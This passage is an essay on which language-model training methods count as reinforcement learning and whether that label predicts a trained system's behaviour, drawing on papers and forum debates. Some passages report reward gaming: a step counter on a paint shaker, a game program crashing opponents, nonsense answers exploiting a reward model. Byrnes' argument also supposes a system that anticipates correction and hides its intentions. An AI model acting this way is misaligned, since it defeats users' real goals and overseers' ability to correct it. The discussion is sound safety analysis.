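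A follow-up paper, *Necessary and Sufficient Oracles* (Rohatgi and Foster, 2025), considers prediction problems in which the label depends on the hidden states behind two observations instead of one. Under a mild technical condition, a method for solving these problems is both necessary and sufficient for efficient exploration in block MDPs. If the learner can also return to any situation it has already seen, ordinary prediction from one observation is enough. Exploration can therefore reduce to supervised learning, but sometimes only to a harder supervised problem than prediction from one observation.

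When recast as reinforcement learning, classification is a one-step task, and a base model's prediction is a series of one-step tasks along a text that its guesses can't change. Exploration therefore adds no computational difficulty of this sort in either case. Recasting them this way doesn't show that training a classifier poses the same problem as training a program that has to discover a good sequence of actions for itself.

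The training of classifiers and base language models can be described as reinforcement learning, and the description can give the correct average update. But each such description either uses the right answers to avoid exploring or discards them and makes the task harder. The update formula could be the same whether or not a developer used reinforcement learning, so an inspector would need to find out where the outputs came from and whether the training procedure used the right answers to correct them.

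## Which methods of fine-tuning language models count as reinforcement learning

Under the broad definition, every common way of fine-tuning a language model is reinforcement learning, even plain imitation of expert answers, because each one increases a numerical objective. The explore-exploit criterion separates the methods, but often not in the way their names suggest.

### Scoring the model's own text

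The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which developers use to turn base models into helpful chatbots. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes the usual steps:

1. Developers fine-tune a base model on good example answers.
2. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to predict which answer they will prefer.
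3. The language model answers more prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a policy-gradient method makes high-scoring answers more likely.

RLHF meets all three conditions. The reward model scores the outputs, and nobody knows the ideal response to a prompt such as a request for a poem about paperclips. The model explores because it picks each word at random, according to the probabilities it assigns to the possible words, so it gives different answers to the same prompt. The training also penalises the model for drifting too far from its starting point.

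To train reasoning models, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker. For a mathematics problem, the checker compares the model's final answer with the known one. The training procedure uses the known answer only to produce a score, and the developers don't tell the model how to reach it, so the method meets condition B.

The usual update here is GRPO. The model writes a group of answers to one question, and each answer's advantage is

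(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation.

If four of 16 answers are right, each right answer gets an advantage of about 1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Distill Where You Fail* (Han, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) aims to fix this weakness.

Rejection sampling looks more like supervised learning. In Costello, Guo and colleagues' *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (2025), a model writes ten solutions to every training problem, a program discards those with wrong final answers, and the developers fine-tune the model on a sample of the rest. The fine-tuned model then repeats the process. Over four rounds, a model with 2 billion parameters improved its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, from 41.9% to 57.6%. A single round on 2,000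 of its own correct solutions raised the score to 52.5%, while the same number of human-written solutions raised it only to 45.5%.

Costello and colleagues present this as self-improvement without reinforcement learning, but they also derive it as a special case of the policy gradient. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) shows that with right-or-wrong rewards, the REINFORCE update is the supervised update on the valid answers, scaled by the share of answers that are valid. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robotics, classifies fitting a robot's action labels as supervised learning even when the robot's own policy collected them. That fairly describes one round of fitting, but rejection sampling repeatedly tries answers of unknown quality, scores them and keeps the good ones, so it meets all three conditions as fully as RLHF does.

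### What the algorithms climb

Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, showed how closely related these algorithms are when every answer is either right or wrong. Their October 2025 note puts them all into one procedure:

1. Pick a question x.
2. Sample M answers from the current model.
3. Give each answer yᵢ a weight Zᵢ that depends on which answers were correct.
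4. Change the model's parameters θ by η × (1/M) × Σ Zᵢ ∇log π(yᵢ | x), where η is the learning rate.

Designers usually justify their choice of weights as a way to reduce noise, but Davis and Recht prove that the weights also determine what the algorithm maximises. Let p be the probability that the model answers a question correctly, however it reaches the answer. The algorithm maximises the average of h(p) over all the questions, where h is an increasing function that depends on the weights.

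| Algorithm | Weight on each answer | h(p) | Multiplies ∇p by | At p = 0.01 | At p = 0.5 | At p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 1 if right, 0 if wrong | p | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Rejection sampling | M divided by the number of right answers if right, 0 if wrong | roughly log p | 1/p | 100 | 2 | 1.01 |
| GRPO | The advantage defined above | roughly 2 arcsin √p | 1/√(p(1 − p)) | 10 | 2 | 10 |

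Rejection sampling in this form is the same trick as MaxRL's division by the number of successes, so h gets closer to the logarithm as M grows. An algorithm that keeps sampling until it has a fixed number of right answers climbs the logarithm exactly. (Costello and colleagues collect thousands of answers before each round of fitting, so the match with their method is looser.)

The arcsine comes from GRPO's division by the standard deviation. A reward that is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)), and the slope of 2 arcsin √p is 1/√(p(1 − p)). The match is exact only if the algorithm uses the true average and standard deviation instead of estimates from a group. Programmers also add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and a larger constant moves h back towards p.

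Since h always rises with p, the choice of h doesn't affect the goal when there is only one question. With several questions, it can change which model is best. Suppose a small model could either answer each of two questions correctly half the time, or answer one correctly 90% of the time and the other 20%. The uneven split has the higher total p, 1.1 against 1.0, and the higher total arcsine, so REINFORCE and GRPO favour it. Rejection sampling favours the even split, which has the higher total logarithm.

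Davis and Recht see no reason to prefer any other h to p itself. A model flexible enough to answer everything correctly would maximise all three objectives. They compare the dispute over GRPO and REINFORCE to a dispute over two standard losses for classifiers. Their result also makes it hard to justify calling GRPO reinforcement learning but not rejection sampling, at least on the basis of what the two maximise.

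### The base model has to succeed sometimes

Davis and Recht also conclude that if neither the base model nor the engineer can produce a correct answer, these algorithms can't make progress, however sophisticated they are.

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) tested this by rewarding models for producing a particular misquotation from the film *Forrest Gump*. The reward was sparse, meaning a model got nothing for coming close. A model that produced the line 3.5% of the time before training did so 99.9% of the time afterwards. One that started at 0.5% reached only 10%, and one that started at zero stayed at zero, although it was the largest of the four models tested.

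There is no fixed threshold. On a competition mathematics problem, a model that started at 3.9% reached only about 10% with a sparse reward. It reached 92% when Clay and colleagues used a dense reward, which gave partial credit for each of five steps in the solution. This shows that reinforcement learning can do more than amplify complete answers the model already gives. But the extra help came from an engineer who had to know a solution to write the partial credits, so Davis and Recht's constraint still holds.

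### Learning from comparisons, teachers and records

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, uses the same kind of human comparisons as RLHF but has no separate reward model and samples no new text during training. For each pair of answers, it minimises

−log σ(β × [m(preferred) − m(rejected)]), where m(y) = log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)).

Here π_ref is the model before training, β is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from the rejected answer to the preferred one. Nobody knows the best possible answer, so DPO meets condition B, but its pairs are fixed in advance, so it doesn't explore. Like offline reinforcement learning, it meets two of the three conditions.

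Learning directly from comparisons leaves out exploration, and this may matter. Training a reward model and then sampling against it tends to work better, and Swamy and colleagues (2026) examined why in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*. They found most support for the explanation that judging answers is often simpler than writing them. A simple judge is easy to learn from comparisons, and the second stage then has to search only among policies that are best according to some simple judge.

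On-policy distillation replaces the judge with a teacher, usually a stronger language model. The student writes its own text, and at every word the training procedure compares the two models' probabilities. In the version that Han and colleagues use, the advantage of a word is

log(teacher's probability) − log(student's probability).

Han and colleagues express GRPO, on-policy distillation and supervised fine-tuning as one policy-gradient formula. The student writes the text in GRPO and distillation, while in supervised fine-tuning the teacher writes it and every word has an advantage of 1. In distillation, if the student gave a word a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the word's advantage is −2.3.

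Distillation shares a formula with reinforcement learning but doesn't meet the explore-exploit criterion. The teacher's probabilities are the ground truth and are available at every word, so the student has nothing to discover. The same is true of the learner that visits new situations and is given the right action in each. The teacher's ability also limits the student's. On four mathematics tests, a small student averaged 47.7% with distillation alone and 51.6% with GRPO. Han and colleagues got 55.4% by using GRPO by default and the teacher only for questions the student failed on every attempt. A single training run can therefore switch between reinforcement learning and supervised learning from one question to the next.

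The Decision Transformer, which Lili Chen, Kevin Lu and colleagues introduced in 2021, makes reward part of the prompt. It trains on records of past behaviour, each labelled with the total reward that followed, and learns to predict the recorded action from the situation and that total. The user then prompts it with a high total, and it predicts the action that would go with that total. Every prediction in training has a recorded answer, as in a base model's training, but nobody has labelled the best actions. The method can also favour actions that succeeded by luck. If most people in a set of financial records who made a million overnight had bought lottery tickets, a model prompted with a million would predict buying a ticket.

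Reinforcement pre-training, which Qingxiu Dong and colleagues proposed in 2025, trains a model to predict the next word but lets it write out its reasoning first. The model earns a reward if its prediction matches the real text. The text gives the correct next word but not the reasoning that would have predicted it, so the model has to find useful reasoning by trial and error. Next-word prediction therefore meets conditions B and C here, although it fails them in ordinary pre-training.

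| Method | Scored outputs | Unknown ground truth | Exploration | Who produces the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | Only by closeness to the expert's answer | No | No | Experts |
| Human feedback with a reward model | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model writes; people's comparisons train the scorer |
| Automatically checked answers | Yes | Yes, for the reasoning | Yes | The model |
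| Rejection sampling | Yes, keep or discard | Yes, for the reasoning | Yes, in each round | The model |
| Direct preference optimization | Yes, in pairs | Yes | No | Usually earlier models, with people as judges |
| On-policy distillation | Yes, at every word | No, the teacher supplies it | Tries its own text, but has nothing to discover | The student |
| Decision Transformer | Yes, by total reward | Partly: the action taken is known, the best one isn't | No | Whoever acted in the record |
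| Reinforcement pre-training | Yes | Yes, for the reasoning | Yes | Existing text, plus the model's reasoning |

### Barely reinforcement learning

Some researchers would not call a method reinforcement learning even if it met all three conditions. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, argued in August 2024 that RLHF is "just barely RL". He imagined training AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, in the same way. People would compare perhaps 100,000 pairs of board positions, a network called a reward model would learn which ones they preferred, and AlphaGo would learn to reach positions that the reward model scored highly. He argued that this would fail because people's impressions of a position are a poor substitute for winning, and because the program would soon find bad positions that the reward model scored highly. Language models trained for too long against a reward model have the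 same problem, and one might answer prompts with "The the the the the the", so developers stop after a few hundred or a few thousand steps.

This is a good argument that the reward is bad, but a system that learns from a bad reward still learns from one. The nonsense answers support calling the method reinforcement learning, since no human demonstrated them and the model could only have found them by exploring. Karpathy's real standard was a reward that is hard to game, and he said nobody had yet convincingly achieved that for language models in an open domain at scale. Automatic checkers have since provided much better rewards for mathematics and programming, but they help less with his other examples, such as telling a joke.

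In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) object instead to the structure of the task. In the usual set-up, the situation at each step is just the prompt plus the words the model has already written, so nothing outside the model responds to what it writes. The only reward comes at the end, and GRPO gives every word in an answer the same credit. Writing an answer then amounts to a single choice among all possible answers. This makes the task a contextual bandit, a problem in which the learner sees some information, makes one choice and receives a reward for it.

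They argue that GRPO therefore reduces to fine-tuning on the model's own filtered answers, making right ones more likely and wrong ones less likely. In their tests with an 8-billion-parameter model, GRPO scored 92.1% on GSM8K and filtered fine-tuning scored 91.5%. The gap was larger on an arithmetic puzzle called Countdown, where a smaller model scored about 71% with GRPO and 66% with filtered fine-tuning.

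The simplification can have odd effects. The original form of GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its length, so a penalty of 1 becomes 0.01 per word in a 100-word answer but only 0.001 per word in a 1,000-word one. Samineni and colleagues argue that this makes wrong answers longer, and that other researchers have mistaken the extra length for better reasoning.

But a one-step task can still be reinforcement learning. Barto and Dietterich's phone caller faces a one-step task and still has to explore. Samineni and colleagues attribute the value of these methods to exploring and filtering by outcome. The equivalence they report between filtered fine-tuning and GRPO is better evidence that filtered fine-tuning is reinforcement learning than that GRPO isn't.

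### When curated data is enough

Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, extend the name to fine-tuning on any data that somebody has filtered for quality. Suppose a reference policy, which could be a person or another model, produced the original data. Their argument has three steps:

1. The new model's expected reward is the average, over the reference policy's outputs, of R × p/π_ref, where p and π_ref are the new model's and the reference policy's probabilities for the output.
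2. For any positive number u, u ≥ 1 + log u. Replacing the ratio p/π_ref by 1 plus its logarithm gives a lower bound on the expected reward.
3. If R is 1 for outputs that pass the filter and 0 for the rest, the only part of the bound that depends on the new model is the log-likelihood of the outputs that passed. Supervised fine-tuning maximises exactly that.

Fine-tuning on curated data therefore raises a lower bound on the expected reward. The bound is close to the expected reward while the new model resembles the old one. When the ratio is 1, both sides of the inequality equal 1, but when the ratio is 10, the lower side is only 3.3.

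Their example of two levers shows how this loses reward. The left lever gives a reward of 1 half the time, and the right one always does. Suppose the data contain equal numbers of pulls on each. After the developer discards the unrewarded pulls, two-thirds of the rest are on the right lever, so a model that imitates them exactly earns 0.83 per pull on average. Always pulling right would earn 1. If the new model generates fresh data and the developer filters again, the odds in favour of the right lever double each time, and after five rounds in total the model pulls it 97% of the time.

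A single pass over curated data is thus closer to offline reinforcement learning, in which the data is scored but the model does no exploring. Rejection sampling adds exploration by repeating the pass. Qin and Springenberg tighten the bound by reweighting the examples as training proceeds, but a tighter bound doesn't always produce a better model. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2025) prove in *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* that Dynamic Fine-Tuning has a tighter bound than ordinary fine-tuning. Yet with 10,000 medical training examples, Dynamic Fine-Tuning lowered a model's average score from 31.4% to 29.2%, while ordinary fine-tuning raised it to 33.4%. They attribute the drop to the model's drift away from its starting point.

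The argument also extends easily to ordinary supervised fine-tuning, which *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) treats as the case in which every example has a reward of +1 and the source of the data is independent of the model. If a reward that never varies is enough, imitation also counts as reinforcement learning, as it does under the broad definition. Under the narrower definition, curation counts only to the extent that someone scored the outputs and rejected some.

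### Long tasks with tools

The one-step objection has become much weaker as developers have moved from single answers to agents. Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, contrast the "degenerate" one-step task with one in which a model searches the web, runs programs or operates a computer. The agent sees only part of the situation, its actions change what happens next, and it may receive rewards along the way. When it runs a command, the computer produces the reply, so the situation now includes more than the words the model has written.

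The tasks are also long. Clay and colleagues estimate that a conversation of several turns can easily involve more than 10,000 actions, counting each token as one, while the famous game-playing systems dealt with 250 to 3,000. This brings back Minsky's credit assignment problem. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) treats agents' work as a sequence of decisions, but the reward still comes only at the end of each episode. If an algorithm spreads that reward evenly over every step, the part of Samineni and colleagues' complaint about credit still applies, even though the environment now responds.

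*CUA-Master* (November 2026) combines the methods to train a computer-using agent in two stages. The first stage fine-tunes the agent on runs that passed verification, adding new runs in each round and restarting from the same base model. The second trains it further in real computer environments, with rewards that depend on whether it completed the task. The developers call the first stage supervised fine-tuning and only the second reinforcement learning. But the first stage also learns from scores, because it selects runs by their outcomes, so going by the developers' labels would miss part of the reinforcement learning.

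## Arguments over whether the label predicts behaviour

Byrnes had a practical reason for drawing up his three conditions. He thinks that when the training procedure lacks the right answers (condition B) and the system has to explore (condition C), it becomes harder to predict what the trained system will do. His comment in the 2024 thread makes the case in a few lines. Spelled out, it has four steps:

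1. Without the ground truth, the training procedure can't correct outputs towards examples that people have supplied.
2. Because the system explores, it tries outputs that nobody has demonstrated, and training strengthens the ones that score well.
3. The designers' examples therefore don't limit what the trained system does.
4. So the designers can't predict its behaviour from examples, as they could if it had learned to copy them.

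Byrnes contrasts a base model with DeepMind's AlphaZero and AlphaStar, which plays the video game StarCraft II. A base model will plausibly continue ordinary internet text in the usual way, but its response to stranger prompts is harder to guess. Byrnes thinks this uncertainty is nothing compared with the uncertainty about AlphaZero, because people are "almost completely in the dark" about what it will do in any non-trivial position. He then asks readers to imagine the same ignorance about a human-level system acting in the real world.

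He concludes only that such a system would need its own safety methods, not that it would be a disaster. He also says that a massive expansion of reinforcement learning on language models would raise new problems. Developers have since carried out much of that expansion.

The argument works as far as step 3, at least for a system that starts from nothing. Language models start from human text, and developers often penalise them for drifting too far from it, so examples still limit them somewhat. Step 4 is weaker, because other things besides examples can make a system predictable. Michie's matchbox machine learned by exploring, and its operator never showed it a good move. Anyone who knows noughts and crosses can still list the moves a fully trained machine might make, because so few moves avoid defeat. A system trained without examples becomes harder to predict when the task allows more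 ways of scoring well.

### A robot and a mountain

Porby replied to Leong that "RL" covers a wide range of methods, and that a developer could even use it to produce the same updates as supervised learning. In porby's view, "avoid RL" is therefore an indirect way of asking for what people really want.

Porby compares two ways of training a two-legged robot to climb a mountain 15 kilometres to the east. In one, the robot gets a reward only after it has climbed the mountain. In the other, it gets a reward at every step, and even a slightly misplaced toe affects the reward. This dense reward makes training easier and tightly constrains how the robot walks.

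Suppose that training with the sparse reward somehow succeeded. Porby asks how likely the robot would be to walk like the other one, or on two legs at all, and how likely it would be to have found a flaw in the physics simulation and launched itself across the world. The reward is the same in every case, so someone who knows only that training succeeded should expect any of a wide range of methods, many of which the designers never considered.

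Under the broad definition, both robots are trained by reinforcement learning, so the label can't explain why one is so much easier to predict. Porby attributes the difference to optimizer freedom, the range of solutions, including unintended ones, that training could realistically find.

The word "realistically" matters because very sparse rewards hardly ever work alone. At half a metre per step, the journey takes 30,000 steps. Even with a 99% chance of getting each step right, an untrained robot would arrive about once in 10¹³¹ attempts, and a policy-gradient method learns nothing from attempts that all earn zero. Porby imagines a "hypercomputer" that could list every possible policy and pick the one with the highest score. It would solve the problem but also "cause infinite cosmic horror", since nothing would steer it away from the worst solutions.

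Real training needs something to guide the search, such as intermediate rewards or a good model of the world. Porby concludes that the extra uncertainty from reinforcement learning is usually too small to justify banning it, though developers should be careful about what they reinforce.

Language models can learn from sparse rewards because the base model supplies the guidance, so they are not a counterexample. They often receive a single reward at the end of an attempt that can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, according to *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency*. As Clay and colleagues' film misquotation showed, a sparse reward achieves nothing without that guidance.

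### From trying everything to copying

Byrnes objected that porby's claim about sparse rewards clearly holds only for current techniques. Future systems might build their own models of the world, or automatically break any distant reward into useful smaller ones, and so find unexpected solutions to hard problems without step-by-step guidance.

Porby replied that those techniques would be guidance too, and described a spectrum from the hypercomputer, which tries every policy, to supervised prediction, which corrects every output. Porby puts MuZero closer to supervised prediction, because the structure of the game and MuZero's model of it heavily guide its search. A future system that explored under the guidance of a strong language model might outperform people in open-ended domains, but people could still predict the direction of its search far better than the hypercomputer's.

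Byrnes agreed that a very structured search works and finds strategies people can partly guess, and that a completely unstructured one won't work but would find bizarre strategies if it did. But he argued that a system can fall between the two. MuZero has enough structure to learn chess and enough freedom to surprise its programmers, who can predict from its source code only that it will probably use strategies that win. He also gave the example of human civilisation, since nobody could have predicted the invention of nuclear weapons by studying the brain's architecture and drives.

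"I don't disagree," porby answered, and made several claims meant to be compatible with what Byrnes had said. According to porby, MuZero-like methods explore more widely than the RLHF of the time and would be more worrying in a general, open-ended environment, but they are still very far from brute-force search. Porby added that some uses of reinforcement learning are safe and others are unwise, and that the name alone isn't enough to tell them apart.

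By this point Byrnes and porby hardly disagreed about how the systems behave, and much of their remaining disagreement comes from their definitions. A reward that grades the position of every toe comes close to specifying the right answer, so the densely rewarded robot barely meets condition B. The label therefore partly tracks optimizer freedom under Byrnes's narrower definition, but not under porby's broad one, because both robots qualify equally under the latter.

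Porby's spectrum is also flawed because it treats all guidance alike. A toe-by-toe reward rules out strange ways of reaching the summit, but an accurate model of the physics simulation rules out nothing and would probably help the robot find the flaw that lets it fly. Guidance like the physics model makes a system easier to train but no easier to predict, and most of the future techniques Byrnes had in mind are of this kind.

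Another participant in the thread agreed that the total amount of reinforcement learning matters less than the type. He was most worried about training that teaches strategies people wouldn't think of or understand, and about rewarding outcomes that a system can, and often does, achieve by cheating. He added that a developer who avoided reinforcement learning altogether might need a much smarter model to get the same amount of useful work, and that a smarter model is more dangerous in other ways.

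### Predicting moves and predicting goals

AlphaZero's moves are unpredictable partly because it plays so well. Anyone who could foresee them all could play chess just as well by making the same moves. This is true of any program that plays better than its programmers, however they built it. IBM's Deep Blue, which defeated world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, relied on search and a largely hand-built evaluation of positions, and its engineers couldn't have foreseen all its moves either.

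AlphaZero's goal, on the other hand, is easy to predict, because it will try to win from any position. With a base model, people can often guess the style of the next paragraph, but the text's apparent goal depends on the prompt. Given the start of a ransom note, the model will probably go on demanding money.

For safety, the range of goals a system might pursue usually matters more than the particular moves it makes. Porby says that using a system safely requires understanding the scope of its optimisation, which is different from knowing its strategies. Nobody can predict exactly which moves MuZero will make, but people can be confident that the original program, trained on board games and Atari, isn't secretly pursuing another aim while it plays.

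That confidence comes from the narrowness of the games, as Byrnes suggested when he asked whether it would extend to a system that could learn about any aspect of the world, including itself. Knowing such a system's goal may not be enough to predict its behaviour. In *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI*, a July 2026 post, Byrnes retells the story of a student who used an evolutionary algorithm to produce a program that played five-in-a-row on an unlimited board. The program learned to request moves so far away that its opponent crashed, and then it won by default. Anyone would have predicted its goal of winning, but not its method. A system that pursued an ordinary goal in a similar way in the real world could do serious harm.

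### Copying what exploration found

Another objection in the thread counts against both views. Suppose a developer trains a policy by reinforcement learning and then trains a second network to imitate it. The second network has learned by supervised learning, since it had the right output for every example. If the copy is good, it behaves like the original, so it is hard to see why it would be any safer. The label can change just as easily in the other direction, as it did when next-word prediction was recast as reinforcement learning.

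In the discussion of *LLMs are (still) mostly powered by imitative learning, not RL*, a July 2026 post, Byrnes says that companies train models to imitate another model's reasoning whenever they can, because it takes much less computing power. They still need reinforcement learning to go beyond the best existing model.

The copy fails conditions B and C, so Byrnes's argument seems to imply that it should be easy to predict. Its examples do limit its behaviour, but a person who hasn't studied the original doesn't know what those examples contain. People can roughly predict a base model because they already know what human writing is like. His argument therefore holds only if the examples come from a familiar source, and it has to cover the system's whole history, not only the last stage of training.

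Porby's view needs the same correction. Imitation leaves the optimizer very little freedom because each example specifies the output, yet the copy behaves as surprisingly as the original, whose own training allowed more freedom. The same comment raises another difficulty for Porby with the example of a network that simulates a computer processor. Even if training constrained the network so tightly that only one correct solution remained, it could still run any program it was given. Similarly, a future language model might solve a hard problem because a user had asked it to simulate a reinforcement learner.

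The objection has limits. A copy can drift into situations that its examples don't cover. It also captures the learner at only one point in time. In comments under his February 2026 post on superintelligent AI, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that language models can imitate "Joe today" and Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of mathematics, but not the way Joe changes during that month. He thinks a model trained on the diaries of 1,000 such students would pick up the theory and the usual misconceptions, but wouldn't learn how to make sense of a completely different subject. If he is right, a developer can copy what a reinforcement learner does now but not what it would go on to learn.

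A commenter replied that this shows only that today's models are poor imitators, and that a perfect imitation would invent things, since human beings invented writing. Byrnes's view is an opinion about what imitation can achieve, and neither he nor the commenter offered a decisive test.

### "Policy" or "agent"

The label can also mislead through the vocabulary that comes with it. Researchers usually call a system trained by reinforcement learning an "agent", a word that suggests planning and goals. In *Think carefully before calling RL policies agents* (2023), Turner compares this habit to a detective who starts calling one of the suspects "the criminal", and recommends the neutral word "policy". "Agentic" is a fair description only once someone has found that the policy plans towards a goal it represents internally.

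Turner says that throughout his doctorate he accepted that reinforcement learning tends to create agents and supervised learning doesn't. He came to suspect that he had believed this largely because of the word "agent". Russell and Norvig's textbook was already using the word in 1995, long before researchers could have studied which ways of training large neural networks lead to planning.

He then looked for better evidence and found several weak pieces. Engineers use reinforcement learning successfully on games and robots, which seem to call for autonomous action. It can strengthen behaviour that nobody could demonstrate, such as a simulated robot's backflip, though Turner thought this may amount only to providing feedback in more situations. Many methods use on-policy data, so a system's present behaviour affects its later training. Brains also seem to use something like reinforcement learning,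 and some people pursue goals. He leaned towards thinking that reinforcement learning leads a pretrained model to combine its abilities to pursue goals. But he didn't consider it much more dangerous than other ways of updating a network, and he warned that a model trained only on text could seek power too.

One reply accepted the change of name but argued that the methods still differ. If reward comes only at the end of a long task, a system has to learn useful intermediate steps, which makes it more likely to form longer-term goals. A text predictor is corrected at every word, so a goal that interferes with prediction is penalised immediately. This argument applies porby's point about sparse rewards to goals. It gives a reason to expect agents from some kinds of reinforcement learning, but not from kinds that give detailed feedback at every step.

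Other replies were about the word itself:

- One commenter preferred to keep the textbook term and explain, when necessary, that an "RL agent" might be only a bundle of reactions to situations. He also thought that calling the whole of AlphaZero a policy would be confusing, since its "policy network" is only one ingredient of the search that picks the move. Someone else answered that Sutton and Barto's definition of a policy explicitly allows for search.
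- A commenter called Max H argued that a policy can't be an agent at all, because it is just a mathematical function. The possible agent is the running system that applies the function again and again, with inputs and outputs connected to an environment.
- A third called the proposal "needlessly pedantic and a losing fight", like telling biologists to stop saying "matrix" because mathematicians use the word differently. Turner answered that he was asking readers to change how they think, and wasn't demanding that the field change its terms.

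Max H's distinction is the most useful of these for predicting behaviour. The same language model can answer one question in a chat window or run for hours with access to a computer, and no one can tell from its training which it is doing.

One commenter expected direct preference optimization to shape a model's goals in a similar way to RLHF because the two methods have the same best solution in theory, although people don't usually call it reinforcement learning. Another replied that it amounts to reinforcement learning if developers repeat it on text the model has newly generated. They could both be right, because the first was talking about the objective and the second about where the data comes from. A developer could therefore test Byrnes's argument by keeping the objective fixed and varying only the exploration.

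### Byrnes's case for a separate approach to safety

Byrnes made a more detailed argument in 2025, in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. He was responding to a book chapter in which David Silver, a leading developer of AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton predicted that AI systems would gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Byrnes agrees with the prediction but denies that Silver and Sutton know how to make such systems safe. He expects these systems to resemble MuZero more than language models, and he says much the same in *Foom & Doom 2* (June 2025) about the safety of future AI based on the brain's algorithms.

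They suggest letting users shape the reward. For example, if a user asks for help getting fit, a neural network could compute a reward from the user's heart rate, sleep and daily steps. Byrnes replies that a capable system could score well by forcing the user to exercise under threat of death, or by attaching the step counter to a paint shaker. Today, developers who see something like this switch the system off, change the reward and try again. He expects that to stop working once a system can plan well enough to anticipate the correction and hide its intentions.

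Language models are usually polite and helpful, but Byrnes argues that this isn't evidence against this pessimistic view, because the two kinds of system get their behaviour from different sources. When a base model sees that people write a certain word in a certain context, training directly makes it write that word there too, so it picks up human manners along with human knowledge.

A reinforcement learner that watches people learns only facts about them. In Byrnes's example, it sees Ahmed queue for ice cream and learns that queuing gets you ice cream. This gives it no reason to queue unless it already wants ice cream, and no reason to care whether Ahmed gets any. Most people care about fitting in and about one another. Byrnes attributes this to innate social drives that nobody yet knows how to write into a reward function.

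This goes further than his 2024 argument that reinforcement learners are hard to predict. Here he predicts that they will be indifferent to human welfare without some new kind of reward. He also answers the objection that trained systems don't literally maximise reward. A system can make mistakes, have inconsistent preferences and want something other than its reward, he says, and still not care whether people live or die. That seems right, but his argument then depends on whether a system has some other source of concern for people, and a language model may have one in its training text.

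In his 2026 posts, Byrnes no longer relies on the label alone and instead draws the line by how a system mainly chooses its actions. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* he reasons that if an AI system founds companies or invents new sciences, something must explain how it keeps finding the right actions. He sees only two workable explanations. Either it searches for actions that achieve its goals, or it imitates people who already know what to do. *RL and search is a terrifying way to build AGI* accordingly warns against any system that chooses its actions mainly by reinforcement learning or by planning. This warning covers planners that don't learn at all, which his 2024 criterion excluded, but not most current language models, even though they are trained with a lot of reinforcement learning.

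Byrnes leaves them out because he thinks they still owe most of their abilities to imitation. He roughly guesses that reinforcement learning takes 20% of their training computation, and it provides far less information per hour of computing than imitation does. He gives the example of a problem that requires 20 correct steps in a row. A model with a 10% chance of getting each step right would almost never solve it. If training raises that chance to 95%, the model will solve it about 36% of the time, but Byrnes wouldn't call the solution genuinely new, because the model could already take every step. But for predicting behaviour, going from almost never to about a third of the time is a very large change.

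A commenter on the same post made the related objection that a model's goals might take up very little information and still matter enormously for safety. The commenter contrasted this with knowing which pastry a bakery is famous for, which takes up information but has nothing to do with safety. Byrnes largely agreed, adding that some goal-like behaviour comes from human text. He believes that reinforcement learning makes language models somewhat more ruthless. He says he can't work out from first principles how quickly it wears away the good behaviour they learned from people, so he looks to data from existing models.

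## Experiments on which features of training predict behaviour

Byrnes has good reason to look to data, and researchers have produced a lot of it since 2025. In most of their experiments, they train copies of one model in different ways and compare how the copies behave. If the label "reinforcement learning" were a good predictor, the copies trained that way would behave alike and differ from those trained on examples.

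### Many attempts at each problem

AlphaZero found strategies that nobody had taught it, so the label suggests that a language model trained by reinforcement learning will learn to solve problems it couldn't solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving models hundreds of attempts at each problem and counting the problems they solved at least once. In mathematics, they compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained by reinforcement learning on automatically checked answers.

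The trained models did better than the base models with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every benchmark when given tens or hundreds of attempts. On one set of problems, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 percentage points ahead of its trained version at 128 attempts.

A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Suppose a base model has a 5% chance of solving each of 100 problems. Training raises that chance to 90% on 60 of them and lowers it to zero on the other 40. The average score on one attempt rises from 5% to 54%. But with 128 attempts at each problem, the base model will solve nearly all 100, while the trained model can solve at most 60.

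Lucky guesses don't seem to explain the base models' success. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest school mathematics problems that the models had solved. The base model had at least one sound solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25. Their further claim, that the base model could already have written the trained model's reasoning, has weaker support because it rests partly on comparing probabilities for only two problems.

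Six reinforcement learning methods gave similar results, but changing the source of the training text made a large difference. A model trained to imitate the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts. It gained new abilities, unlike the models trained with reinforcement learning, although the label suggests that models trained by exploring would be the ones to gain them.

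The source of the training text explains both results. A model that learns from its own attempts can only strengthen what it already sometimes writes, as Davis and Recht also argue about base models, whereas a teacher can supply solutions that the model would never have written. Earlier results in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox and colleagues, 2020) similarly suggested that reinforcement learning improves a translation program only where the program is already close to the right translation.

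### What later studies found about new abilities

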